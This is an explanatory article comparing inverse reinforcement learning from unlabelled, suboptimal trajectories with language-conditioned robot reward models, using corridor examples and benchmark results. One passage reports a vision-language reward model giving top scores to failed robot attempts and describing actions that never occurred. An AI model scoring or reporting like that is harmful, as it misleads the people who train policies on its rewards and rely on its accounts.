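# Inferring a task from unlabelled, ambiguous and suboptimal trajectories, compared with learning a reward from language

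## What is given and what must be recovered

Reward inference is the problem of working out an agent's goal from recordings of its behaviour. Its best-known form is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and in 2000 he and Andrew Ng derived three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

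The main practical motive for inferring a reward from trajectories is that good reward functions are hard to write by hand. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging into a crowded motorway. A designer might award +1 for each action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic and −1 for each action that does the opposite. This covers only one part of a safe merge. The designer would also have to account for things like how much room to leave in front and behind, and balance each addition against the rest. Recordings of people merging are much easier to obtain than a good hand-written reward.

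Somebody who wants a task done can also say what it is. "Put the mug on the top shelf" states the goal, but the learner must still judge how well a given stretch of behaviour fulfils it. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2026) claim in *Supervised Reward Inference* that recovering the task from behaviour is the harder problem. Their paper first circulated in February 2025, and the current version is in volume 7 of the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* and on the programme of the Reinforcement Learning Conference in Montréal, 15–17 August 2026. Whether their claim is right depends on exactly what information is given in each problem, so the definitions come first.

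### An environment with its reward removed

Suppose an agent starts in cell 5 of a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10. At each step it moves one cell left or right, except that a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its goal is either cell 2 or cell 8, and the episode ends when it reaches its goal.

The cells are the *states* and the two moves are the *actions*. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state once the agent has acted (in this corridor every move works, so the probabilities are all 0 or 1). A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state: "always step right" is a policy, and so is "step right with probability 0.6". The *reward function* $R$ gives 1 to the goal cell and 0 to every other. The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards discounted:

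$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state after $t$ steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a delay reduces the return. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the goal in cell 8, an agent that walks straight there arrives at step 3 and gets a return of $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. An agent that wanders and arrives at step 11 gets about 0.31. An *optimal* policy has the highest possible expected return. The states, actions, transitions, reward and discount factor together form a Markov decision process (MDP), called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action.

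An observer receives the MDP without its reward function $R$, written MDP∖R, and $N$ trajectories, $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N$, all from one task. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states, with or without the actions between them. The agent in the recording is called the *demonstrator*, though it may not intend to demonstrate anything. The observer has to produce a reward function that accounts for what the demonstrator did.

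"Accounts for" needs a definition. In the classical version, the demonstrator is an expert, and the observer looks for a reward function under which the expert's policy is optimal. For example, Pieter Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) treats the expert as trying to maximise a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. But optimality is only one possible link between reward and behaviour. More generally, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) holds that an IRL problem is not fully stated until it includes a *behaviour model*, a map from a reward function to the policy that a demonstrator with that reward would follow.

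With a behaviour model in hand, the inference becomes an application of Bayes' rule. Write $\pi_R$ for the policy that the model assigns to reward $R$, and $P(R)$ for how probable $R$ was before anyone looked at the recordings. Then

$$P(R \mid \tau_1, \dots, \tau_N) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_{i=1}^{N} \prod_{t} \pi_R(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

where $a_{i,t}$ is the action at step $t$ of trajectory $i$. The transition probabilities drop out because they are the same whatever the reward. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), showed how to obtain an answer in this form, a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single winner. The formula is short and the computation usually isn't, since each candidate $R$ requires solving for the policy $\pi_R$.

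The output can be a reward function or, if one skips that stage, a policy that earns a high return under the true reward. Either is judged against the true reward, not by its resemblance to the demonstrator. Suppose the goal is cell 8 and the demonstrator steps towards it with probability 0.6. A perfect copy needs about fourteen steps on average to cover three cells. Copying also generalizes poorly. An imitator that has learned "mostly go right" will press against the wall if it finds itself in cell 10, whereas one that has learned "the goal is cell 8" will turn round. Arora and Doshi argue more generally that a small change in the environment can make a learned policy useless while the reward function still applies.

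### Unlabelled, ambiguous, arbitrarily suboptimal

Textbooks such as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still define IRL as recovering a reward function from a set of expert demonstrations. The trajectories that concern Schwarzer and colleagues are poorer data because they are unlabelled, ambiguous and suboptimal.

A trajectory is *unlabelled* when it comes with no reward values, quality score, ranking or description of the task. For example, a doorbell camera might film a neighbour walking up and down the street to look for her lost cat, but the clip comes with no description of what she is doing. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay for the AI Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning, see an advantage in using unlabelled data. Any record of human behaviour becomes potential data, from website logs and online videos to history books, while supervised learning needs people to produce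 labelled examples for each task. However, they doubt that current techniques can exploit much of it. Only the task being inferred has to be unlabelled. Labels may exist for other tasks, and the method of Schwarzer and colleagues depends on them because it trains a network on tasks whose reward is known.

A trajectory is *ambiguous* when more than one goal fits it. If someone walks to a café and finds it shut, they may have wanted a drink or just a walk. Steinhardt and Evans point out that an observer who assumes people know everything relevant will wrongly infer that the person wanted a walk, because someone who knew the café was closed would have gone only for the exercise. They also describe a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. The hypothesis that this person simply likes boring tasks correctly predicts their behaviour on 99 of the 100 days.

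Demonstrations are ambiguous even when the demonstrator is competent. If every state has reward zero, every policy is optimal, so the all-zero reward is consistent with any behaviour. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still mentions this degenerate case when it sets up the problem. More demonstrations of the same kind do not remove the ambiguity, because infinitely many reward functions fit an expert's demonstrations however many there are (*Reward Compatibility*, 2025). Much of this ambiguity is harmless, since changes such as doubling every reward affect no decision. It matters when the possible rewards lead to different behaviour in some situation. For example, wanting a drink and wanting a walk lead to different choices when the café is open and it is raining.

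*Suboptimal* behaviour earns less return than the demonstrator could have had. People forget their passwords and reset them repeatedly, and an observer who took the key-presses at face value might conclude that they enjoy resetting passwords. Steinhardt and Evans give a numerical example. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Each day she can work, at a cost of 1, or wait, at no cost; finishing brings a reward $R$ that shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. A rational agent would write the paper on day one or never, but Alice waits until the last possible day. Steinhardt and Evans fitted a model that treats her as optimal apart from random noise, and after six days of waiting it gave a high probability to the conclusion that she does not care about the paper ($R$ below the cost of the work). They fitted a second model to the same choices, changing only the assumption about how Alice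 turns wants into actions. This model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a pattern of impatience in which the immediate present gets extra weight, and it never became confident that she does not care about the paper.

The word *arbitrarily* means that the behaviour can be bad to any degree and in any way. A demonstrator may act at random most of the time, head precisely for the wrong spot, or not attempt the task at all. Schwarzer and colleagues include "behaviors intended to communicate goals rather than achieve them". For example, a customer who points at a pastry behind the glass doesn't get hold of it, but she shows clearly which one she wants. In one of their experiments, a simulated robot arm reaches towards the place where an object should end up but never picks the object up.

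"Arbitrarily" needs two qualifications. First, the behaviour must carry some information about the task. If the customer waved her finger at random, no method could recover her order. Second, Schwarzer and colleagues need the behaviour, however strange, to come from the same distribution at the time of use as in training.

Unlabelled trajectories usually come grouped by task. The grouping is information too, because it means the observer can assume that all $N$ trajectories for a task share a single goal. When recordings of several tasks are mixed, the observer has to group them by goal while still working out what the goals are. Some methods do this by alternating between clustering the trajectories and inferring the goals.

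Actions are often missing from the trajectories. This doesn't matter in the corridor, because two successive cells reveal the move between them. Steinhardt and Evans ask the reader to imagine a film of two pilots flying a plane. The film shows only part of the cockpit and skips forward in time, and an action may be as slight as a nudge of the controls or a nod. If somebody attacks one pilot and he hits back by reflex, the observer also has to decide whether the blow counts as an action that reflects his values. An off-the-shelf action classifier would make that decision without anyone noticing. Schwarzer and colleagues avoid having to identify actions by giving their network only observations.

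### The other input

The alternative is a *direct specification*, an input that states the task or labels the behaviour. An instruction is the most explicit kind. A ranking of trajectories, or a score for each one's progress, gives less information but still a lot. For example, if someone reports that the walk ending in cell 7 went better than the walk ending in cell 3, cell 2 is unlikely to be the goal.

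A reward model given an instruction judges the trajectory by the standard that the instruction sets. In reward inference, the observer must instead reconstruct the standard from the trajectory. The standard is then used to judge other behaviour, usually that of a policy trained later.

Schwarzer and colleagues argue that trajectories that are unlabelled, ambiguous and arbitrarily suboptimal pose different technical problems from direct specifications, and demand a different architecture and training algorithm. A network that reads a set of recordings does have to differ from one that reads a sentence, at least in how it handles its input. But that doesn't show that learning from trajectories is harder. "Harder" could mean several things, each of which needs its own evidence: the input leaves more undecided, training takes more labelled data, or the finished reward fails more often once someone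 trains a policy on it.

A fair comparison also has to include the difficulties of learning from language. An instruction can be ambiguous, as "Go to the end of the corridor" is when it fits both cell 0 and cell 10. Even with a precise instruction, such as "Put the mug on the shelf", it can be hard to tell from camera images whether the mug is on the shelf. But the learner doesn't have to guess that the task is about the mug and the shelf.

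### Ten steps in the corridor

An observer can calculate how uncertain the goal remains after seeing a trajectory. Suppose the observer initially considers cells 2 and 8 equally likely to be the goal, and knows that the demonstrator steps towards its goal with probability 0.6 and away from it with probability 0.4. The recording shows six steps to the right and four to the left, in this order: right, left, right, left, right, right, left, right, left, right. The demonstrator is now in cell 7 and has reached neither goal.

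If the goal is cell 8, the probability of exactly this sequence is $0.6^6 \times 0.4^4 \approx 0.00119$. If the goal is cell 2, each step to the right was a mistake, and the probability is $0.4^6 \times 0.6^4 \approx 0.00053$. Both numbers are tiny, as they would be for any particular sequence of ten steps, and only their ratio matters:

$$\frac{0.6^6 \times 0.4^4}{0.4^6 \times 0.6^4} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^2 = 2.25$$

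Each step to the right multiplies the odds for cell 8 by 1.5 and each step to the left divides them by 1.5, so the four steps left cancel four of the six steps right. The two goals were equally likely at the start, so the remaining two steps right make the odds for cell 8 $1.5^2 = 2.25$ to 1, a probability of $2.25/3.25 \approx 0.69$. An observer who guessed cell 8 would be wrong almost a third of the time, even though the demonstrator is only one cell away from it.

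A longer recording would not improve on this if the demonstrator still reached neither goal. It would still be between cells 3 and 7, at most two cells from where it began, so the odds could not exceed 2.25 to 1 in favour of either goal. Seeing it reach a goal would settle the matter. More trajectories could nearly settle it: three independent ones that each break off in cell 7 give odds of $2.25^3 \approx 11.4$ to 1, a probability of 0.92. The instruction "Go to cell 8" would have settled it without any recordings.

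The calculation also depends on the figure 0.6, which the observer did not get from the recording. If the demonstrator stepped away from its goal with probability 0.6, the same ten steps would favour cell 2 by the same ratio, 2.25 to 1.

Someone who has only trajectories must therefore answer four questions in order, because each answer limits the next. The first is which goals one could distinguish using the data, even if the demonstrator made no mistakes. The second is what to assume about the demonstrator, or pay people to label, when the data are not enough to decide between goals. The third is which network and training objective to use to turn trajectories into rewards. The fourth is how to test whether a policy trained on the resulting reward function does the task that the demonstrator had in mind.

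## How a reward is learned from a language instruction

A *language-conditioned reward model* judges how well a recording fulfils an instruction such as "Go to cell 8". It takes the camera images up to step $t$, written $o_{1:t}$, together with an instruction $\ell$, and outputs a number:

$$r_t = f(o_{1:t}, \ell)$$

The ten-step recording from the corridor starts in cell 5 and ends in cell 7. If the score is the share of the distance from start to goal that the agent has covered, the recording scores $(7-5)/(8-5) \approx 0.67$ for "Go to cell 8". It scores 0 for "Go to cell 2", because the agent ends further from that goal than it started. Neither score depends on whether the demonstrator steps towards its goal with probability 0.6 or 0.4, whereas that change reversed the conclusion of an observer who had to infer the goal from the same ten steps.

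In the corridor, $f$ is computed with a subtraction and a division. For a robot in a kitchen, $f$ has to work on video and with instructions that were not in the training data. Methods for building $f$ differ mainly in where the scores come from.

### Scores from a pretrained model or a program

The simplest methods train no reward model. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) review them in the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*. One group of these methods, from 2022 to 2024, uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned images. One network turns an image into a vector, the other does the same for text, and training pulls the vectors of an image and its caption together. The reward is how closely the vector of the current camera image aligns with the vector of the instruction. A picture of a mug on a shelf should score higher against "a mug on a shelf" than a picture of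 a mug on a table would.

This needs no robot data, but the survey describes such scores as a rough prior about meaning, not a calibrated measure of progress. A single image also doesn't show what happened before it. For example, a closed drawer looks the same before the robot starts as it does after the robot has put the spoon inside and shut the drawer.

Another approach from the same years has a language model write the reward function as a program. The model gets the instruction and a list of the variables it may use, such as object positions. For the corridor it would write something like `1 if cell == 8 else 0`, which is the reward function $R$ of the original problem. For the mug it might combine the distance between mug and shelf with a bonus once the gripper has let go. A person can read such a program and correct it. These methods work best in simulation, because a real kitchen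 has no variable that stores the mug's position.

Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, return to pretrained models but use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes video and text together and produces text. Their prompt states that the video shows a robot completing the instructed task, and asks whether the statement is true. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the word "True":

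$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid o_{1:t}, \ell)$$

Repeating this for longer and longer pieces of the video gives a curve of progress over time. TOPReward doesn't require the model to write down a percentage, which open VLMs do badly. An earlier method, GVL, did. Chen and colleagues tested both methods on 497 successful recordings, using the same open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The rank correlation between the scores and the true order of the frames was 0.94 for TOPReward and 0.32 for GVL.

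A score that rose with time regardless of the instruction would do just as well on that test, so Chen and colleagues also paired 150 successful videos with instructions from other tasks. The average reward fell from −1.68 to −5.04, which corresponds to typical probabilities of about 0.19 and 0.006. The score therefore depends on the instruction, but it isn't a probability of success in the ordinary sense, since the model typically gave "True" a probability below 0.2 even when the robot had done what it was told. The method is also sensitive to the format of the prompt. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose interface imposes a chat format, TOPReward did worse than GVL (0.43 against 0.57) on a different set of recordings.

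### Using the clock as a label

A successful demonstration can be given rough progress labels without manual annotation. If it has $T$ frames, frame $t$ is labelled $t/T$, which assumes that the robot gets steadily closer to finishing. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took episodes from 24 datasets, sampled eleven evenly spaced frames from each episode, and labelled them 0.0, 0.1 and so on up to 1.0. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B to predict the label from a frame and the instruction.

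The average error fell from 0.378 to 0.302, and the share of exactly correct labels rose from 13.1% to 13.9%. Both results are still poor. Answering 0.5 every time would give an average error of 0.27 if the test frames are spread evenly over the eleven labels, as the training frames are. Yet Wu and colleagues report that the progress scores improved policies on held-out simulated tasks and on all four real tasks they tried. A reward can apparently be wrong about many individual frames and still be useful for training.

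Elapsed time is a bad label for progress when the demonstrator pauses, fumbles or undoes earlier work. If every training video ends in success, the model also has no examples of progress falling. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) creates such examples by playing part of a demonstration backwards and labelling it with falling progress. It trains a language-conditioned reward model on a small set of demonstrations, uses that model to add rewards to the same demonstrations, and trains a policy on the result. The policy can then practise a new variation of a task using only rewards from the reward model, so nobody has to demonstrate the variation.

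The gains over the baselines were up to 2.4-fold on measures of reward quality and twofold in simulated learning, and pretrained policies for a real two-armed robot improved fivefold. However, rewinding can produce failures that would never really happen, such as water rising back into the jug when a pour is played backwards.

### RoboReward: making failures out of successes

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) creates examples of failure and partial progress from the same successful videos by changing only the instructions. Its main source, Open X-Embodiment, pools about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot, each with a written instruction. All of the demonstrations succeed, so they all deserve the top score for their original instructions. For example, one video shows a robot putting a pepper into a pot on the stove, as instructed. The same video counts as partial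 progress for "place pepper in the shelf", because the robot moved the pepper, and as a complete failure for "clean the pot on the stove".

To swap a video's instruction, GPT-5 mini first describes the video in detail and plans commands that the video would satisfy to different degrees. A small text model, Qwen3, then writes one command for each score below the maximum. GPT-5 mini checks every command against the video and discards those whose score does not fit. Lee and colleagues also cut successful episodes short, keep the original instruction, and have GPT-5 mini check the lower score given to each shortened video in the same way.

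The scores run from 1 to 5 and apply to the final state:

| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the goal |
| 2 | A small change, far from sufficient |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
| 4 | One minor requirement unmet |
| 5 | Every requirement met |

A second source, RoboArena, contains natural failures. People had scored robots' attempts at tasks from 0 to 100, and Lee and colleagues converted these scores to the five levels. They fine-tuned the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL on a training set of 45,072 scored examples.

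They chose five levels after an experiment on three simulated manipulation tasks. Policies trained on a learned progress score did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward, while policies trained on a learned yes-or-no success score did much worse. In the same simulator, they took reward models from different stages of training, measured how accurate each was on held-out episodes, and trained policies with them. The correlation between accuracy and policy performance was 0.83. This supports testing reward models on recordings, which takes far less work than training a policy each time. But the correlation comes from only three simulated tasks and from successive versions of one model, which are more alike than models from different laboratories.

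For the main test, they ran 22 models, including two of their own, on 2,831 episodes whose scores a person had checked. They measured each model's error as the average number of levels between its score and the correct one. The general-purpose models all date from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
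| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before fine-tuning | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

Surprisingly, GPT-5 mini beats the larger GPT-5. One possible reason is that GPT-5 mini planned and checked the synthetic examples, and the human checkers read its reasoning before they accepted or rejected a score. On RoboArena, where people gave the scores, GPT-5 mini does slightly worse than the untuned Qwen3-VL 8B. RoboReward 8B is the most accurate there too, but fine-tuning helped less. Its error is 0.079 lower than the untuned model's, compared with 0.227 lower on the whole benchmark.

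When Lee and colleagues trained the 4B model without the swapped instructions and clipped videos, its overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, but its error on RoboArena stayed about the same (0.797 against 0.806). Training on these generated failures clearly helps a model recognise failures of the same kind. The evidence that it helps with natural failures is weaker, because the only natural failures in the test come from a robot platform that the model had already trained on.

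Then they trained real policies. A robot arm that could already do a little practised two tasks, with rewards from a person, from RoboReward 8B or from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model built for robotics. The success rates are out of 20 trials:

| Source of reward | Move toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
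| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

With only 20 trials, chance could explain the gap between RoboReward and the human on either task, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between ten successes and two with the toy monkey. A person could also easily spot the Gemini model's mistakes. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed, 2 out of 5 to one that opened it, and 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the monkey hanging in the gripper above the towel. Its description of the closed-drawer video included a firm grasp and a pull that never happened. Lee and colleagues suggest that this description was based on what typically happens when a robot reaches for a handle, not on what the gripper did in the video.

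### Robometer: comparing trajectories

A failed attempt is hard to score. If a robot lifts a marker, carries it to the pen holder and drops it, is that 60% progress or none? It is much easier to say that the attempt was worse than one in which the marker ended up in the holder. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, train on such comparisons. Their model takes an instruction and two videos and minimises three losses together:

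$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}}$$

The progress loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}}$ uses the clock labels $t/T$ on expert demonstrations, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}}$ trains the model to recognise the frame in which the task is complete. The preference loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ penalises the model for picking the wrong video in a pair as the better execution. The pairs need no new human judgements. Some contain an expert demonstration and a failed attempt at the same task, and others contain a video and a rewound copy of it. Liang and colleagues also pair videos of two different tasks and show the model the instruction for only one of them, which is another form of instruction swapping. Both videos always have eight frames, so the model can't judge them by length.

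The training data contain over a million trajectories from 21 robot platforms. For the test, Liang and colleagues collected 976 new recordings at three institutions. Part of the test measures how well the model ranks failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one:

| Training | Correlation with frame order in successful videos | Ranking of attempts (τ) |
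|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The correlation with frame order hardly changes while the ranking score doubles. So a model can follow successful demonstrations almost perfectly and still be bad at telling success from failure, which is necessary for training a policy. RoboReward 4B scored 0.50 on the ranking test. Robometer reached 0.55 when Liang and colleagues trained it on RoboReward's data, so some of Robometer's advantage comes from its larger dataset.

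They also used Robometer to train a real robot arm. Within 45 minutes of practice, success on a simple task rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. However, Lee and colleagues designed RoboReward to score short episodes after they ended, and here it had to guide the robot during the attempt and decide when to move on to the next stage.

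The teams that developed Robometer and TOPReward each compared the two methods and got opposite results. Liang and colleagues, who developed Robometer, give TOPReward a ranking score of only 0.13. Chen and colleagues, who developed TOPReward, find that it follows the order of frames better than Robometer (0.94 against 0.86) and is better at matching videos to the right instructions. They find the two nearly equal at telling successes from failures. Each team tested on recordings it had collected. TOPReward is also sensitive to format, so small differences in how Liang and colleagues prompted the model could have lowered its score. Until somebody outside both teams repeats the comparison, it isn't clear that training a reward model on a million trajectories works better than asking a well-chosen question of a model with no reward training.

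### Executions that go wrong and recover

Many real attempts mix success and failure. For example, a robot may drop a bottle, then pick it up and finish the task. A good progress score should decrease when the bottle drops and increase afterwards, but the usual test checks whether the score rises with frame order, so it counts the decrease as an error.

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset built for this case, with 3,156 recordings of one type of robot handling parcels and medicine bottles. In 263 of them, the robot makes a mistake and then recovers. People marked the stages of each task and the exact frames of each mistake. The model's target is a progress value that rises steadily within a stage, falls during a marked mistake no faster than it had been rising, and then climbs again to reach the end of the stage on time.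 If progress stands at 0.4 and has been rising by 0.01 per frame, a mistake of 20 frames brings it down to 0.2. This rule is a convention, which Wang and colleagues call a proxy, and it can understate a loss, since a dropped bottle may undo all the work in a single frame.

Their model, REMORA, outputs a probability for each of 201 levels of progress. When two moments of a task look alike, the probabilities can have a peak for each, and the average of the two peaks would fit neither moment. REMORA instead picks the peak closest to its previous estimate. On the bottle task, where 25 of 120 test recordings contain a mistake, this rule gave an average error of 0.033, compared with 0.060 for a version that used the median of the probabilities. SARM, an earlier model that Wang and colleagues trained on the same targets, had an error of 0.035 but put the frames in a slightly better order than REMORA.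 On the parcel task, where only one test recording contains a mistake, the rule made almost no difference.

So the best of these models tracks recoveries fairly well, but it was trained on hand-marked examples of the same two tasks. Wang and colleagues did not test RoboReward, Robometer or TOPReward on their recordings, so how well a general model would perform on them is unknown. Robometer's results on failure detection suggest that performance would vary by task. On 100 attempts in new scenes, its F1 score, which is 1 for a detector that misses nothing and raises no false alarms, averaged 0.81. The score was 0.94 for moving a banana and 0.58 for folding a towel.

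### The trajectory as the thing scored

All these models are given the task before they process the first frame, so a clumsy trajectory can be a useful training example for them. If a robot told to open a drawer misses the handle, the correct score is low. In reward inference, where the task is unknown, the same miss is misleading evidence about the robot's goal.

The labels depend on knowing the task. People wrote an instruction for every demonstration in Open X-Embodiment, so a successful video can count as 5 out of 5 without anyone scoring it. People also scored the attempts in RoboArena and marked the mistakes involving the medicine bottles. The model also relies on pretraining on images and text, which gives it some idea of what a drawer is and what "open" means. This pretraining seems to contribute a lot. When Liang and colleagues replaced Robometer's pretrained VLM with an enlarged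 version of the small ReWiND network, the ranking score fell from 0.64 to 0.01.

Pretraining would also help an observer without an instruction recognise the drawer, but it would not determine whether the person reaching for it wanted a spoon or wanted to wipe the handle. Schwarzer and colleagues supply that missing information with training tasks whose reward is known. If the resulting reward function has to work from camera images, it must also detect whether the drawer opened, which is still difficult for RoboReward and Robometer.

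Chen and colleagues also tried a version of TOPReward that comes close to inferring the task from the video. They measured how probable the words of the instruction were, given the video, rather than asking the model whether the video completed the instruction. This version was a worse measure of progress. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model gives a high probability to the name of any object in view, so an apple on the table makes "peel the apple" likely before anyone has touched it.

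Instruction swapping also shows how much having the text helps with scoring. A video of the pepper going into the pot is a valid example of failing to put it on the shelf, because the score depends only on what happened and what the instruction asked for. Swapping doesn't work in reward inference, where the network has to learn how people behave when they have a given goal. Someone who wanted the pepper on the shelf would probably have reached for the shelf, and even a clumsy attempt would have looked different from the video. Each new goal therefore needs new behaviour from a demonstrator who has that goal, or from a simulation of one.

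## Which goals an optimal demonstrator's trajectories can tell apart

Suppose the demonstrator in the corridor never makes a mistake. Its first step then shows whether its goal is cell 2 or cell 8, whereas ten steps by the error-prone demonstrator left the odds at only 2.25 to 1. One step is enough because the observer has only two candidate goals to consider. Someone who films a stranger has no short list of goals and must consider every reward function that would make the stranger's behaviour optimal.

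Infinitely many rewards fit an optimal demonstrator's behaviour, including the all-zero reward, which fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and began by describing exactly which rewards fit a given policy.

### The feasible reward set

A policy is optimal if no single departure from it pays. That is, in every state, taking some other action once and then going back to the policy must not give a higher return. Write $Q_R(s,a)$ for the expected return, under reward $R$, of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the expert's policy $\pi_E$ from then on. The *feasible reward set* contains every reward function that passes this test:

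$$\mathcal{R}(\pi_E) = \{R : Q_R(s, \pi_E(s)) \ge Q_R(s,a) \text{ for every } s \text{ and } a\}$$

Once the policy and the transitions are fixed, each $Q_R(s,a)$ is a weighted sum of rewards, so every condition is a linear inequality. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, restate Ng and Russell's proof and write the inequalities for an alternative action $a$ in all states at once:

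$$R_\pi - R_a + \gamma\,(T_\pi - T_a)(I - \gamma T_\pi)^{-1} R_\pi \succeq 0$$

Here $R_\pi$ and $R_a$ list the immediate reward in each state for the expert's action and for $a$, and the matrices $T_\pi$ and $T_a$ hold the corresponding next-state probabilities. The product $(I - \gamma T_\pi)^{-1} R_\pi$ lists the expert's return from each state. The formula therefore adds the immediate advantage of the expert's action over $a$ to its later advantage, and requires the total to be at least zero in every state.

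If an expert always heads for cell 8, a reward of 1 in cell 8 passes the test in cell 5, because the return is 0.81 from cell 6 and only 0.66 from cell 4. A reward of 1 in cell 2 fails in cell 3, because the expert steps right when a step left would collect the reward. A reward of 0 everywhere passes in every cell, because every return is 0.

If two rewards satisfy the constraints, so does their sum, and so does either one multiplied by a positive number. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) fix the scale by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1. This excludes the all-zero reward but still allows one that gives every state and action the same amount, which is equally useless. A program that looks for any reward satisfying the constraints may return that one.

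Early methods chose one reward from the set by a rule of thumb. Choi and Kim describe a version that chooses the reward under which the expert's actions beat the alternatives by the largest total margin, with a penalty on the reward's size that favours few non-zero entries. This preference is reasonable, but it doesn't come from the recordings. According to *Offline Inverse RL*, Metelli and colleagues recast the problem in 2021 as computing the whole feasible set and leaving the choice until later.

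### Potential shaping

Some members of the feasible set seem to point to the wrong goal. To construct one, give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add a payment for each change of potential:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The reward can now depend on the action and on the next state $s'$ as well as on the present state. Over a path of $n$ steps, the extra payments add up to

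$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state between the first and the last is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so these terms cancel. If the potential is 0 wherever an episode can end, the term $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ is 0 for every completed path, and it shrinks towards 0 on a path that never ends. That leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent can't affect because it can't change where it starts.

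In the corridor, let the goal be cell 8 and let $\gamma = 0.9$. Let the potential be minus the distance to cell 2, $\Phi(s) = -|s-2|$, except in cell 8, where the episode ends and the potential must be 0. A step left from cell 5 now earns $0.9 \times (-2) + 3 = 1.2$, and a step right earns $0.9 \times (-4) + 3 = -0.6$. Anyone who saw only these two rewards would think the goal was cell 2.

But the three steps from cell 5 to cell 8 give rewards of −0.6, −0.5 and 5, which discount to $-0.6 - 0.45 + 4.05 = 3$. A detour through cell 4 gives 1.2 for the step out and −0.7 for the step back, then the same three rewards two steps later, for a discounted total of $1.2 - 0.63 + 0.81 \times 3 = 3$. Pacing between cells 5 and 4 forever also adds up to 3. Including the original reward for reaching cell 8, the straight walk has a return of 3.73, the detour 3.59 and the pacing 3, so walking straight to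 cell 8 is still optimal.

The potential has to be 0 where the episode ends. If cell 8 had the potential of −6 that the distance formula gives it, the reward for the last step would be −0.4 instead of 5, and the straight walk would have a return of about −0.65. Pacing forever would still have a return of 3, so the agent would stay away from its goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than potential shaping or multiplication by a positive number can make the learned policy suboptimal in some environment.

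An observer could rule out the shaped reward in the corridor by assuming that reward depends only on the cell, because the shaped reward for leaving cell 5 is 1.2 in one direction and −0.6 in the other. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that Ng and Russell made this assumption in their 2000 analysis. But it is an assumption about what demonstrators can want, and their behaviour in the corridor can't confirm it.

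### What unlimited data would settle

A reward function is *partially identifiable* when even unlimited data can narrow down the possibilities but not determine which one is correct. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much uncertainty about the reward remains with various kinds of data, assuming that the observer has the right model of how the data arise.

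| Unlimited data of this kind | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
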